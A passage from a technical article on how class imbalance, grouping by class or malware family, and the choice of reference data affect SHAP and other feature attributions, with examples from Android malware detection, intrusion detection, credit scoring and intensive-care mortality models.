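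This test is weak evidence here because it measures how well the selected variables predict for all patients, not whether the ranking describes the model's treatment of those who died. But a small change is also to be expected with measurements such as blood pressure, which have some attribution for nearly every patient. In a linear model with a small minority class, a normally distributed variable that is one standard deviation higher in the minority has a class-wise average only about 1.5 times as large there as in the majority. Feature B, by contrast, has an average of 2.0 in one class and zero in the other. Such gaps are more likely when features are usually absent and tied to a single class, as app permissions can be.

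## Averaging by malware family: Android malware detection

Android apps are a good test of group averages because most features are absent from most apps, malware is rare, and some features occur in only one malware family. *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (Melis, Maiorca and colleagues, 2018) averages attributions separately for benign apps, for all malware and for the largest malware families. Its results also show where family averages stop helping.

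### Drebin and the relevance vector

Melis and colleagues explained versions of Drebin, a detector that examines an app's files without running it. Drebin collects text strings of eight kinds: hardware the app needs, permissions it requests, permissions it uses, names of its components, events it responds to, calls to restricted system functions, calls to suspicious ones, and network addresses. Each string is a feature whose value is 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. The standard model is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds the weights of the strings present to a constant and flags the app if the total is at least zero.

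The data consist of 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, so malware makes up 4.4% of the total. An app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it, and as benign if none did. By the earlier formula, a feature used only in malware outranks a feature used only in benign apps overall only if its class-wise average is more than 21.6 times as large.

Melis and colleagues call the attribution vector the relevance vector. It is the gradient times the input, scaled so that its absolute values add up to 1, with the signs kept. Multiplying by the input matters because the gradient alone would often give high scores to strings that the app doesn't contain. In the linear SVM, the gradient is the weight, so an app containing three strings with weights of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.4 has relevances of 50%, 30% and −20%.

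Because of the scaling, a string's relevance also depends on what else the app contains. In the linear SVM's explanations, the largest relevance is 26.9% in one benign app but 3.0% in an app from the Plankton family, presumably because the Plankton app contains many more strings. Apps with few strings therefore tend to contribute larger individual values to the average.

The global explanation is the signed mean of these vectors over a group of apps, with strings ranked by the absolute value of their mean attribution. A string's attributions cannot cancel in the linear SVM, because its weight has the same sign in every app, but they can in the two nonlinear models that Melis and colleagues also explained. These are an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares an app with training examples, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

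A random forest has no useful gradient, so the explanations come from a surrogate, an RBF SVM trained to imitate the forest's predictions. The surrogate agreed with the forest on more than 99% of test apps on average. But only about 3,000 of the roughly 67,000 apps in each test set were malicious, so a disagreement rate just under 1% could, at worst, affect more than a fifth of the malware.

### What the averages showed

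Melis and colleagues computed averages for 17 groups: benign apps, all malware, and the 15 largest malware families, which range from FakeInstaller with 901 apps to GoldDream with 67. They first averaged these results over each of the eight kinds of string. Requested permissions and suspicious calls stood out as signs of malware. This makes sense, since most malware needs permission for what it does, such as reading contacts or sending text messages.

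This coarse view understates the importance of kinds with many strings, because a few important strings are averaged with all the unimportant ones. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the detector on a similar dataset and found that 347,007 of its 389,957 features were component names or network addresses. Developers choose these strings freely, and many have no meaning outside one app. A few component names can therefore be decisive even if the average for component names is low.

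The detailed view used the five highest-ranked features of each of the 17 groups. Some features ranked in the top five for more than one group, so the 85 places held only 44 different features. The families still had recognisable signatures. They differed in whether they communicated by text message or over the web, in what information and resources they accessed, and in specific component names and web addresses.

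All three models had very similar average relevances, but they did not all detect the same malware. The linear SVM correctly flagged an app from a small family called SmsWatcher, while the random forest classified it as benign. The SVM, unlike the forest, had learned the names of the app's components as a signature. The averages did not show this difference because SmsWatcher is so rare.

### Diluting the SmsWatcher signature

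The name of one SmsWatcher component, SMSForwarder, accounts for 9.72% of the relevance in the linear SVM's explanation of the app, nearly as much as the permission to send text messages. But the name occurs in only 0.04% of malware, or about two apps, and in practically no benign apps.

The table compares it with two common features of the same app. LAUNCHER is a standard entry that marks the component to run when an app opens. The last two columns assume that each feature has the same relevance wherever it occurs, which is rough but good enough to show the scale of the dilution.

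| Feature | Relevance in this app | Share of malware | Share of benign apps | Average over malware | Average over all apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAUNCHER | −6.26% | 93.56% | 96.42% | −5.9% | −6.0% |
| Permission to send texts | 10.94% | 53.89% | 3.19% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| SMSForwarder | 9.72% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.004% | 0.0002% |

Averaged over malware, the text-message permission is about 1,500 times as relevant as SMSForwarder, although the two are almost equally relevant in this app. SMSForwarder's average is about 23 times larger over malware than over all apps, but still negligible. LAUNCHER ranks first over all apps, although it is almost equally common in both classes.

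A far larger share of malicious apps than benign apps request the permission, but there are so many benign apps that about 3,900 of them request it, compared with 3,000 malicious ones. More than half of the permission's average over all apps would therefore reflect benign apps.

Averaging by family could keep SMSForwarder's contribution visible. If the SmsWatcher family consisted of just the two apps with that name, and both resembled the published example, SMSForwarder's family average would be 9.72%. But SmsWatcher is not among the 15 families that Melis and colleagues averaged. Those families cover 4,273 malicious apps and leave out 1,342, or 24%. Melis and colleagues warn that averaging can soften the contribution of features that are highly relevant for only a few samples.

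Family averages help with larger families. A name from the apperhand software kit has a relevance of 1.70% in the Plankton app. The name occurs in 10.95% of malware, or about 615 apps, and the Plankton family has 609 apps. If these are largely the same apps and 1.70% is typical of them, the name's average relevance is about 1.7% over the Plankton family, 0.19% over all malware and 0.008% over all apps.

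SmsWatcher's signature is also split over several columns. Two other component names, SMSActivity and SettingsActivity, have the same relevance as SMSForwarder, 9.72%, probably because the three names always occur together and training therefore gives them equal weight. Together they account for 29% of the explanation, far more than the permission. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) examines the same effect in Windows malware by adding exact copies of features and tracking how SHAP credit moves from the originals to the copies. Adding up the columns for strings that always occur together gives their combined relevance, whichever group of apps the analyst averages over.

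### Features and apps that family averages leave out

Some features are removed before there are any attributions to average. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, about 37% of them malware, and extracted 9.69 million Drebin-style features. To make training feasible, they kept only the 4,561 features with a variance above 0.001.

A feature present in a share $p$ of apps has variance $p(1-p)$, so this rule removes any string found in less than about 0.1% of apps. SMSForwarder, which occurs twice among the 126,944 apps in the Drebin data, would be far below that limit. The rule can also remove the signatures of larger families. The 100 largest LAMDA families have a median size of 535 apps, or 0.05% of the dataset. If the rule were applied to all years together, it would remove a string found in every app of such a family and nowhere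 else.

In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) apply the same threshold to a vocabulary taken only from 2013 training apps, cutting 501,525 static features to 2,390. Strings that first appeared in later malware can't be features. This keeps later data from leaking into training, but it also means that attributions for a new family can only involve strings from the 2013 apps.

A filter based on the whole dataset thus has the same bias towards common features as an average over the whole dataset, and class-wise averages can't correct it. An analyst could instead keep strings that are common within at least one family, but would need to set a minimum family size, because every string in a single-app family is common to the whole family.

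Family labels are also incomplete. Haque and colleagues got theirs from AVClass2, a tool that reconciles the names used by antivirus companies. AVClass2 distinguished 1,380 families, but more than 150,000 apps, roughly 40% of the malware, had no family label. A separate average over the unlabelled malware would at least show that these apps exist, though it would pool many unrelated strains.

### Differences within a family

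The average attributions for a malware family can describe few of its members, even when the family is large and correctly labelled. Daoudi and colleagues took the ten largest families in their version of the Drebin data and listed the five strings with the highest positive weights in each test app. If every app in a family had the same explanation, the family's combined list would contain five distinct strings.

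| Family | Apps | Different strings in their top fives |
|---|---|---|
| DroidKungFu | 142 | 48 |
| FakeInst | 98 | 48 |
| BaseBridge | 48 | 30 |
| BatteryDoctor | 30 | 9 |

These counts exaggerate the variety in some families, because a single unusual app can add as many as five strings. Most apps within DroidKungFu share their top features, as do most within BaseBridge, but FakeInst apps often do not. For FakeInst, it would be useful to report how common each string is within the family as well as its average relevance.

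The number of strings with positive weights also ranged from four to more than a hundred per app. Five strings may therefore be the whole explanation for one app but only a small part of the explanation for another, even in the same family.

### Ransomware by family and date

The direction of a feature's effect can differ between ransomware families. To demand payment, some ransomware locks the screen and some encrypts the user's files. In *Uncovering Android Ransomware with Explainable AI*, Scalas, Maiorca and Giacinto explained a detector based on system calls and requested permissions. They averaged the attributions of ransomware samples separately by family and by creation date.

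The same feature's average attribution could be positive, indicating ransomware, in one family or period and negative, indicating a legitimate app, in another. Scalas and colleagues point out that ransomware misuses legitimate functions. For example, encryption protects private data in ordinary apps, and screens that users can't dismiss can prevent accidental touches. A call to such a function may therefore be suspicious only alongside others.

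The signed mean of each family shows these opposite effects separately, but they could cancel in a signed mean over all ransomware. Each sign is still relative to a baseline, and Scalas and Giacinto (2023), in *Improving malware detection with explainable machine learning*, note that different baselines can be used to answer different questions.

*Explanation-Driven Characterization of Android Ransomware* (Scalas, Rieck and Giacinto, 2021) suggests that this kind of analysis could help security teams detect new ransomware families early. This is plausible if a new family has an unusual combination of attributions, but an average by date can change even when no family's attributions do.

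### Changing behaviour or a changing mix of families

Daoudi and colleagues collected 15,892 malicious apps from each of three years. The family labelled jiagu made up 28% of them in 2017, 50% in 2018 and 79% in 2019. If a feature had a constant relevance of 5% in jiagu apps and none elsewhere, its average over malware would rise from 1.4% to 2.5% to 3.9%. The model would seem to rely on the feature more, although only the mix of families had changed. *TIF* (2025) finds that the shares of the ten largest families in its Android data also fluctuate from month to month.

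Averaging by family within each period separates the two causes. If jiagu's own average stays at 5%, the rise comes from the changing mix of families. The method needs families that persist across periods, but Haque and colleagues found only ten that appeared in every year from 2013 to 2024, excluding the missing year 2015. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes a related approach by Kalný and colleagues, who train decision trees for six Windows malware families in successive time windows.

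Haque and colleagues measured how much explanations change by comparing the 100 features with the largest SHAP attributions in consecutive months. The Jaccard distance between the two lists, which is 1 minus the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists, was usually close to 0.9. At that distance, the lists share only about 18 features.

Some of this turnover is probably due to chance, because each month's list came from just 100 test apps. A family that makes up 1% of the apps would be missing from 37% of such samples. The same procedure gave lower and more stable distances on API Graph, an older dataset, which suggests that real changes also contributed. Comparing two random samples from the same month would show how much distance sampling alone produces.

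### Averages by type of network attack

Recent work on network intrusion detection often groups by attack type, the counterpart of a malware family. *Explainable AI for Enhancing IDS Against Advanced Persistent Kill Chain* (2025) ranks features separately for each phase of a long-running attack. For example, the longest idle time in a connection helps distinguish the reconnaissance phase from normal traffic.

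The imbalance can be much greater than in the Drebin data. In the test set of *Explainable Threat Attribution for IoT Networks Using Conditional SHAP*, two kinds of flooding attack account for 90% of 297,816 network flows, while only 91 flows are brute-force attempts to guess a password. The time between packets ranks first overall, as expected when most traffic is rapid floods. For brute-force attacks, the variance of packet sizes, the duration of the flow and counts of connection signals are also prominent. If a feature mattered only in those 91 flows, its average over all flows would be almost 3,300 times smaller than its average over the brute-force flows.

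Even so, *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks features by their mean absolute contribution across all predictions, so that analysts can check the model against what they know about network attacks. This check is reasonable for common attacks, but a model could pass it while using features in ways that make no sense for a rare attack.

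Separate rankings add less when attack types have similar top features. In *XAI and Statistical Analysis for Reliable Intrusion Detection in the UAVIDS-2025 Dataset*, which uses drone-network data without severe class imbalance, the same four features have the most impact for most classes. But its plots for flooding attacks show that nearly every feature has mostly near-zero attributions and a long tail. The averages for that class therefore depend heavily on a minority of its samples, and the attack labels don't distinguish these from the rest.

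## How reference data and imbalanced training change the attributions

Averaging by class or by family changes only how an analyst combines the rows of an attribution matrix. Class imbalance has already affected the entries in two ways. The reference data usually have the same class mix as the dataset, and a model trained on few minority samples, or on many copies of them, may use its features differently.

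### What reference data do

SHAP needs the model's score when only some features are known, but most models can't run with missing inputs. The usual solution, described in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025), is to take each row of the reference data, overwrite the known features with values from the sample being explained, run the model and average the scores. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the reference data therefore changes the quantity SHAP estimates, not just the accuracy of the estimate.

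Other methods, such as integrated gradients, often compare the sample with a single baseline input. An early version of SHAP for neural networks did the same, using the average input. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that for a whole set of reference rows, the correct procedure is to compute the SHAP values against each row separately and then average them. If a share $\rho$ of the reference rows belongs to the minority, a sample's attribution is therefore

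$$\phi_j = (1-\rho)\,\phi_j^{\text{vs maj}} + \rho\,\phi_j^{\text{vs min}}$$

where the two terms compare the sample with majority rows only and with minority rows only. With 1% minority rows, the comparison with the majority has 99% of the weight. An analyst who computes both terms once can combine them for any class mix without running the model again.

### Conditional and interventional values

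There are two common ways to define the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) describes both:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. Suppose the only known feature is that a patient is pregnant. The conditional version averages over the ages of pregnant patients. The interventional version combines pregnancy with the ages of all patients, including 80-year-olds. If the features are independent, the two versions are equal.

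Papers differ on which version is standard. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) defines SHAP with the conditional version, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional version the most common. Both cite Lundberg and Lee, who defined the values conditionally but estimated them as if the features were independent.

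### Why the signed mean is zero

Conditional SHAP values have a signed mean of exactly zero for every feature if the explained samples follow the same distribution as the reference data. For any set $S$, averaging the conditional expectation over all samples gives back the overall average:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[v_{\text{cond}}(S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S\bigr]\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\bigr]$$

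A SHAP value is a weighted sum of differences $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$. Both terms have the same average, so each difference averages to zero, and so does the SHAP value.

With two classes and a minority share of $\pi$, the class means must cancel:

$$\pi\,\bar\phi_{j,\text{min}} + (1-\pi)\,\bar\phi_{j,\text{maj}} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\bar\phi_{j,\text{min}}}{\bar\phi_{j,\text{maj}}} = -\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

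If a feature's signed attributions average to zero over the whole dataset, its mean attributions in the two classes are either both zero or opposite in sign. With a 1% minority, the minority's mean is 99 times as large in magnitude as the majority's. A signed mean close to zero in the majority is therefore not evidence that the model ignores the feature there.

This proof doesn't carry over to interventional values when features are dependent. Suppose two features are always equal, both $+1$ or both $-1$ with equal probability, and the model is $f = x_1 x_2$. Every real sample then has a score of 1. When the first feature becomes known, SHAP combines it with the second feature of a random row, so the expected score drops to 0. It returns to 1 when the second feature becomes known. The first step therefore averages $-1$ and the second $+1$, so neither averages zero.

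Even so, the SHAP values in this example are zero, because each feature comes first in half of the orders. In general, attributions cancel over all pairs of rows from one dataset. Swapping the sample and the reference row and reversing the order of the features takes the same steps backwards, so every attribution changes sign.

But this holds only if the unknown values come from whole reference rows. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also defines the product of marginals, a distribution that draws each feature independently. With unknown features drawn this way, the expected score in the example is 0 when at most one feature is known and 1 when both are. Each feature then gets $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ in every sample, so its signed mean is $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

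The result also requires the attributions to explain the same output for every sample. The true class varies between samples, so the signed mean attributions for its probability, which divide up a model's accuracy, don't have to be zero.

### A linear model with three sets of reference data

Suppose a linear model gives a feature weight $w$, and the feature's mean is $\Delta$ higher in the minority than in the majority. The earlier formula for linear models, $w(x_j - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[x_j])$, gives the interventional SHAP value even if the features are dependent. If the minority makes up a share $\rho$ of the reference data, the reference mean is $\rho\Delta$ above the majority's mean. The feature's mean attribution is therefore $(1-\rho)w\Delta$ in the minority and $-\rho w\Delta$ in the majority.

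| Reference data | Minority mean | Majority mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% minority | $0.99\,w\Delta$ | $-0.01\,w\Delta$ | $w\Delta$ |
| Balanced | $0.5\,w\Delta$ | $-0.5\,w\Delta$ | $w\Delta$ |
| Majority only | $w\Delta$ | $0$ | $w\Delta$ |

Changing the reference data shifts the attributions of all samples by the same amount, so the difference between the classes stays $w\Delta$. In a nonlinear model, the shift can vary from sample to sample.

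Reference sets are often kept small to save computing time. A random set of 100 reference rows has a 37% chance of containing no rows from a class that makes up 1% of the data, as do the monthly samples of 100 apps. In the linear model, if the class is missing, the minority mean rises only slightly, from $0.99\,w\Delta$ to $w\Delta$, but the majority mean becomes zero.

### How reference data change a ranking

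In the invented dataset with features A, B and C, an absent feature had an attribution of zero, which is equivalent to using a baseline with every feature absent. SHAP with real reference rows gives different attributions. Suppose each feature is a yes-or-no property that adds its earlier amount (0.5 for A, 2.0 for B and 3.0 for C) to the log-odds of the samples that have it. A new feature, G, adds 0.2 to the log-odds of half the samples in each class. The table shows the mean absolute attributions over all 10,000 samples.

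| Reference data | A | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features absent | 0.495 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| 1% minority | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.1 |
| Balanced | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.153 | 0.1 |
| Majority only | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.1 |

With the natural 1% mix, A falls from first place to third. Nearly every sample has A, so having it hardly distinguishes a sample from the average. G now ranks first because it varies within the majority, and B ranks second. So with SHAP and natural reference data, features that vary among majority samples are more likely to hide a minority feature than features that all majority samples share.

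Balanced reference data put B first because every majority sample now has an attribution of $-1.0$ for lacking B. These samples supply 99% of B's overall mean, so B's rank does not come from the minority counting for more.

The equal-weight averages are much more stable. A has 0.25, B has 1.0 and G has 0.1 in all four rows. C has about 0.15, except with balanced reference data, where it rises to 0.285 and passes A. B always ranks first and G last. For A and B, changing the reference mix lowers the average attribution size in one class by as much as it raises it in the other. These changes cancel exactly only if each feature's attributions keep the same sign throughout a class, which often isn't true of real features.

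### Balanced reference data in intensive care

Liu and colleagues also ran a comparison in which they changed only the reference data. They explained the same validation patients twice, once using reference patients drawn from the training set at the natural death rate and once using equal numbers of deaths and survivors from that set.

Eleven variables changed rank here too, though not the same eleven. Creatinine and temperature were among the five that fell, and heart rate and lactate were among the six that rose. As before, Liu and colleagues trained new models on the highest-ranked variables from each ranking:

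| Variables kept | AUC, natural reference data | AUC, balanced reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0.733 | 0.747 |
| Top 4 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Top 5 | 0.772 | 0.778 |
| Top 6 | 0.785 | 0.784 |
| Top 8 | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| Top 11 | 0.814 | 0.821 |

With 12 or more variables, the difference was at most 0.001. Reference data with 20%, 30% or 40% deaths gave 0.736 for the top three variables, so most of that gain appeared only at 50% deaths. The improvement in variable selection is small and was measured on one dataset with one network.

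Liu and colleagues also marked 14 patients whose SHAP values didn't fit the general trend for a variable, such as an old patient whose age appeared to lower the risk of death. Eleven of these outliers disappeared with balanced reference data. This couldn't happen in a linear model, where changing the reference data shifts every patient's value for a variable by the same amount, so the change must come from interactions in the network or from errors in Deep SHAP, the approximation they used. The approximation probably matters, because only four variables changed rank on the same network with Gradient SHAP, another approximation.

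Two more outliers disappeared when Liu and colleagues balanced the explained patients. Balancing kept only about a tenth of the survivors, so these two patients were probably no longer in the plot. Their SHAP values would not have changed, because a patient's SHAP values don't depend on which other patients the analyst explains.

In the linear example, unbalanced reference data nearly double the minority's mean SHAP value, from $0.5\,w\Delta$ to $0.99\,w\Delta$. Liu and colleagues argue that such data probably lead to overestimated SHAP values for the minority, but the larger value correctly measures how far a patient who died differs from the average patient.

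### Less stable explanations as defaults become rarer

Imbalance can also make explanations less reproducible. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, made defaults progressively rarer in data on UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020. Both LIME and SHAP became less stable, and two public credit datasets gave similar results.

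LIME is partly random, so it can give different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) deals with this kind of instability. Training the model on a different sample of loans can also change the explanations, even if the explanation method is deterministic.

Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, used a similar design on four public datasets. They created training sets of constant size with default rates from 1% to 30%, with 25 sets for each rate, and trained a new model on each set. They explained every model's predictions for the same 300 loan applicants. For each applicant, they measured how much a feature's rank varied between models and how much its importance varied, as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

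The importance values from both LIME and SHAP varied more as defaults became rarer, especially at default rates below 5%. The ranks followed this pattern less consistently, and on two of the four datasets the variation in SHAP ranks didn't rise steadily with imbalance.

The trend is convincing as a practical warning, but the number of defaulters and their overlap between training sets changed along with the imbalance. On the home-equity loans, a training set has about 38 defaulters at a 1% default rate and about 1,130 at 30%. The sets at 30% include every available defaulter, so all 25 models learn from the same ones. At 1%, two training sets would have only about one defaulter in common. Some of the instability therefore comes from training on a small number of defaulters who differ from set to set, and a bank with a 1% default rate but 50,000 defaults might see much less instability.

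Ballegeer and colleagues also used each resampled training set to fit the explainers, so the reference data changed along with the model. Most of the 300 applicants didn't default, and their attributions can shrink towards zero when the reference data contain few defaulters. Dividing by a mean near zero inflates the measured variation. The ranks don't have this problem, which may be why they showed a less regular pattern.

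### Explaining rare frosts

Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, studied the minority class directly. Their neural network used eight weather variables to predict whether frost damage occurred in a Polish municipality on a given day. Only 1% of the data were frost events. On the test set, the network's F1-score (which combines precision and recall) was 1.00 for ordinary days and 0.51 for about 300 frost events.

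The test of an explanation used 100 slightly altered copies of a frost event, each made by moving the event about 5% of the way towards a typical real sample from a nearby cluster. It excluded copies whose predicted class changed. Robustness is the average rank correlation between the event's explanation and those of its copies. Consistency is the rank correlation between the event's explanation and a weighted average of the copies' explanations.

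| Method | Robustness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 89.3% | 97.6% |
| DeepLIFT | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 76.8% | 89.9% |
| Ensemble of the three | 79.0% | 89.2% |

DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline input back through the network, did best. When the researchers added random noise instead of moving samples towards real ones, integrated gradients lost more robustness for frost events than for ordinary days. Testing stability with random noise can therefore make explanations for the minority class look worse than they are.

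High robustness means that similar inputs get similar explanations, not that the network has learned what causes frost damage. If precision and recall are about equal, an F1-score of 0.51 means that roughly half the network's frost alarms are false and that it misses roughly half the frost events. Vascotto and colleagues didn't vary the class mix or the baseline, so their results are better evidence about the choice of attribution method than about the effect of imbalance.

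### Oversampling and class weights change the model

Developers often deal with imbalance during training by copying minority samples or generating synthetic ones (oversampling), discarding majority samples (undersampling), or increasing the penalty for errors on the minority class (class weights). Each method produces a different model, so the explanation describes that model and not the one trained on the original data.

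In the simplest case, the new model differs only by a constant in its log-odds. If training raises the effective minority share from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the constant is

$$\ln\frac{\pi'(1-\pi)}{(1-\pi')\pi}$$

Raising the positive class from 1% to 50% of the training data adds $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ to every predicted log-odds. SHAP values in log-odds stay the same, because the constant affects the prediction and the average prediction equally. SHAP values for probabilities can change a lot. Suppose one feature raises a sample's probability from 1% to 10%, and another raises a different sample's from 50% to 90%. In the balanced model, the first goes from 50% to 92% and the second from 99.0% to 99.9%. The first feature's effect grows from 9 to 42 percentage points and the second's shrinks from 40 to 0.9, so their ranking reverses.

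In practice, balancing the training data usually changes the model by more than a constant. Stando, Cavus and Biecek (2023), in *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems*, applied six balancing methods to 21 datasets with between 1.5 and 130 majority samples per minority sample. They trained logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on the original and balanced data. They explained every model on the same test data, which they did not balance, so that differences in the explanations would come from the models and not from the samples explained.

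They compared partial dependence curves, which show the average prediction as one feature varies, and ignored vertical shifts. All six methods changed the curves of logistic regression considerably. The curves of boosted trees with random oversampling changed least. Near Miss, which keeps the majority samples closest to the minority, changed both the curves and the variables' importance most. For logistic regression, some of the change could come from a different constant in the log-odds, which alters the shape of a curve drawn in probabilities.

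Balancing may not make equally good models disagree more about how to rank variables. Cavus and Biecek (2024), in *An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods*, compared sets of models with nearly equal performance on 20 datasets. After balancing, the models in a set made conflicting predictions more often, but their disagreement about the order of the variables didn't change significantly. This is weak evidence of no effect, partly because the printed formula for this disagreement uses the highest rank correlation with the reference model, which selects the most similar model instead of the most different one. The measure also compares models within a set, so it can't show whether balancing changed the ranking itself.

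Dube and Verster (2024), in *Interpretability of the random forest model under class imbalance*, raised the fraud rate in a payments dataset from 1% to 5%, 10% and 15% by oversampling, and the share of departing customers in a bank dataset from 20% to 50%. The SHAP ranking of the features changed in both datasets, and SHAP values generally became smaller as the classes became more balanced. The predicted probability for one payment rose from 3.5% to 97%.

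Dube and Verster oversampled before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the model, the class mix of the test data and probably the reference data all changed together, and it is hard to tell which of these changed the rankings. In the linear example, changing only the reference data, from 1% to 15% minority, lowers the minority mean from $0.99\,w\Delta$ to $0.85\,w\Delta$. Oversampling before the split also makes the reported gains in accuracy unreliable. At a 15% fraud rate, each original fraud appears about 15 times, so nearly every fraud in the test set has an exact copy in the training set.

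Weighting errors individually can also make explanations less stable. Ballegeer and colleagues trained versions of four model types that weight each error by the money at stake, counting a missed default as a loss of 75% of the loan. At every default rate, the SHAP values of these models varied more between training sets than those of the ordinary versions, and the variation grew faster as defaults became rarer. The weighted boosted model saved slightly more money than the ordinary one, but its AUC was lower, at 0.803 compared with 0.837.

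### Choosing reference data

The best choice depends on what the analyst wants to compare a sample with.

| Question | Reference data |
|---|---|
| Why does this score differ from the average score in use? | a random sample of the cases the model will see |
| What makes minority samples stand out from ordinary ones? | majority samples only |
| What separates the classes, if neither is the default? | equal numbers from each class |
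| What makes this sample unusual among similar ones? | samples similar to it |
| How did retraining change the model? | the same reference data and explained samples for both models |

*RelShap* (2026) argues that it hardly matters whether the reference rows come from the training data or the full dataset, provided their distributions match. Balancing the reference data breaks that match, so it is a poor choice here. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) instead selects reference rows that resemble the anomaly being explained. The resulting attributions are harder to average because each has a different baseline.

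Balanced reference data can also hide an effect. In the linear model, a sample halfway between the two class means has an attribution of $+0.5\,w\Delta$ against the majority and $-0.5\,w\Delta$ against the minority, so the balanced average is zero. *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) warns about this kind of cancellation and suggests using medians or other quantiles instead of the mean. With two classes, it is simpler to report the comparisons with majority and minority rows separately.

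## Finding groups of samples the model treats alike

Averages by class or family require labels, and often nobody has labelled the group that matters. In the mortality model, the people whose high blood protein raises their risk share no label, and about 40% of the malware in the LAMDA collection has no family name. An analyst can instead look for such groups in the model's behaviour by clustering the attribution vectors, searching for groups in which a feature has unusual attributions, or splitting the data until a feature has a similar effect throughout each part.

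### Clustering attribution vectors

Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, group samples by their explanations. Their method, GAM (Global Attribution Mapping), has four steps:

1. Drop the signs of each attribution vector and divide it by its total, so that the entries add up to 1. Rank the features by these weights.
2. Measure how much the rankings differ for every pair of samples.
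3. Find $K$ medoids, which are real samples that serve as cluster centres. Start with $K$ random samples and assign every other sample to the nearest one. Then make the new centre of each cluster the member with the smallest total distance to the rest, and repeat.
4. Report each medoid's vector as the explanation of its cluster, along with the number of samples in the cluster.

For the distance, they offer a weighted version of Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of features that two samples rank in opposite orders. If $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights of feature $j$ in the two samples, then

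$$D(a,b) = \sum_{(j,k)\ \text{in opposite order}} (a_j b_j)(a_k b_k)$$

where each pair of features counts once. Compare a sample with weights $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ to one with $(0.3, 0.6, 0.1)$. Only the first two features have swapped places, so the distance is $0.18 \times 0.18 = 0.0324$. If the last two features swap instead, giving $(0.6, 0.1, 0.3)$, the distance is $0.03 \times 0.03 = 0.0009$. A swap at the top of the ranking therefore counts 36 times as much here.

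Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data with two features. In one group of samples only $x_1$ predicts the class, and in the other only $x_2$ does. They trained a small neural network, which reached 99% accuracy. They then used LIME to explain its predictions for 2,000 test samples.

| Expected group sizes | Sizes found by GAM | Weight of the useful feature in each medoid |
|---|---|---|
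| 1,000 and 1,000 | 953 and 1,047 | 93% and 95% |
| 1,500 and 500 | 1,436 and 564 | 94% and 87% |

In the unequal test, GAM found groups of 72% and 28% where the true shares were 75% and 25%. A single average over all the samples would have ranked $x_1$ first by a wide margin and not shown that the network does not use it for a quarter of the samples.

The sizes depend on the attribution method, though. With integrated gradients, Ibrahim and colleagues got groups of 610 and 1,390, which match neither design, and the sizes changed greatly with the baseline input. A cluster's size is therefore a poor estimate of how many samples the model treats in a certain way unless it stays about the same across several baselines.

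GAM's published distance formula also treats two samples as identical when no feature has a non-zero weight in both. In the invented dataset from earlier, a majority sample has the weights $(1, 0, 0)$ for A, B and C, and most minority samples have $(0, 1, 0)$. Every product $a_j b_j$ is therefore zero, and so is the distance. The faster alternative that Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, a weighted Spearman distance, uses the same products and has the same flaw. Their test could not reveal it because even the less useful feature had 5% to 13% of the weight in each medoid, so the products were never all zero. For words or app permissions, the ordinary Euclidean distance between scaled vectors is safer.

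Dropping the signs in step 1 can also merge groups, because it hides whether a feature raised or lowered a payment's fraud score.

### Clustering patients by SHAP values

Lundberg and colleagues clustered the people in their mortality data by signed SHAP values. Clustering the raw measurements would mean comparing kilograms with years, and irrelevant measurements would count as much as relevant ones. SHAP values are all in the units of the model's score, and features the model barely uses have values near zero, so they hardly affect the distances between people. Lundberg and colleagues call this supervised clustering because the model has learned from the outcome which differences between people matter.

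Hierarchical clustering starts with every person in a separate cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. Here it produced many groups of people with a similar risk of death for similar reasons. Two people with the same predicted risk can be in different groups, for example if one is old and the other has an alarming blood test result.

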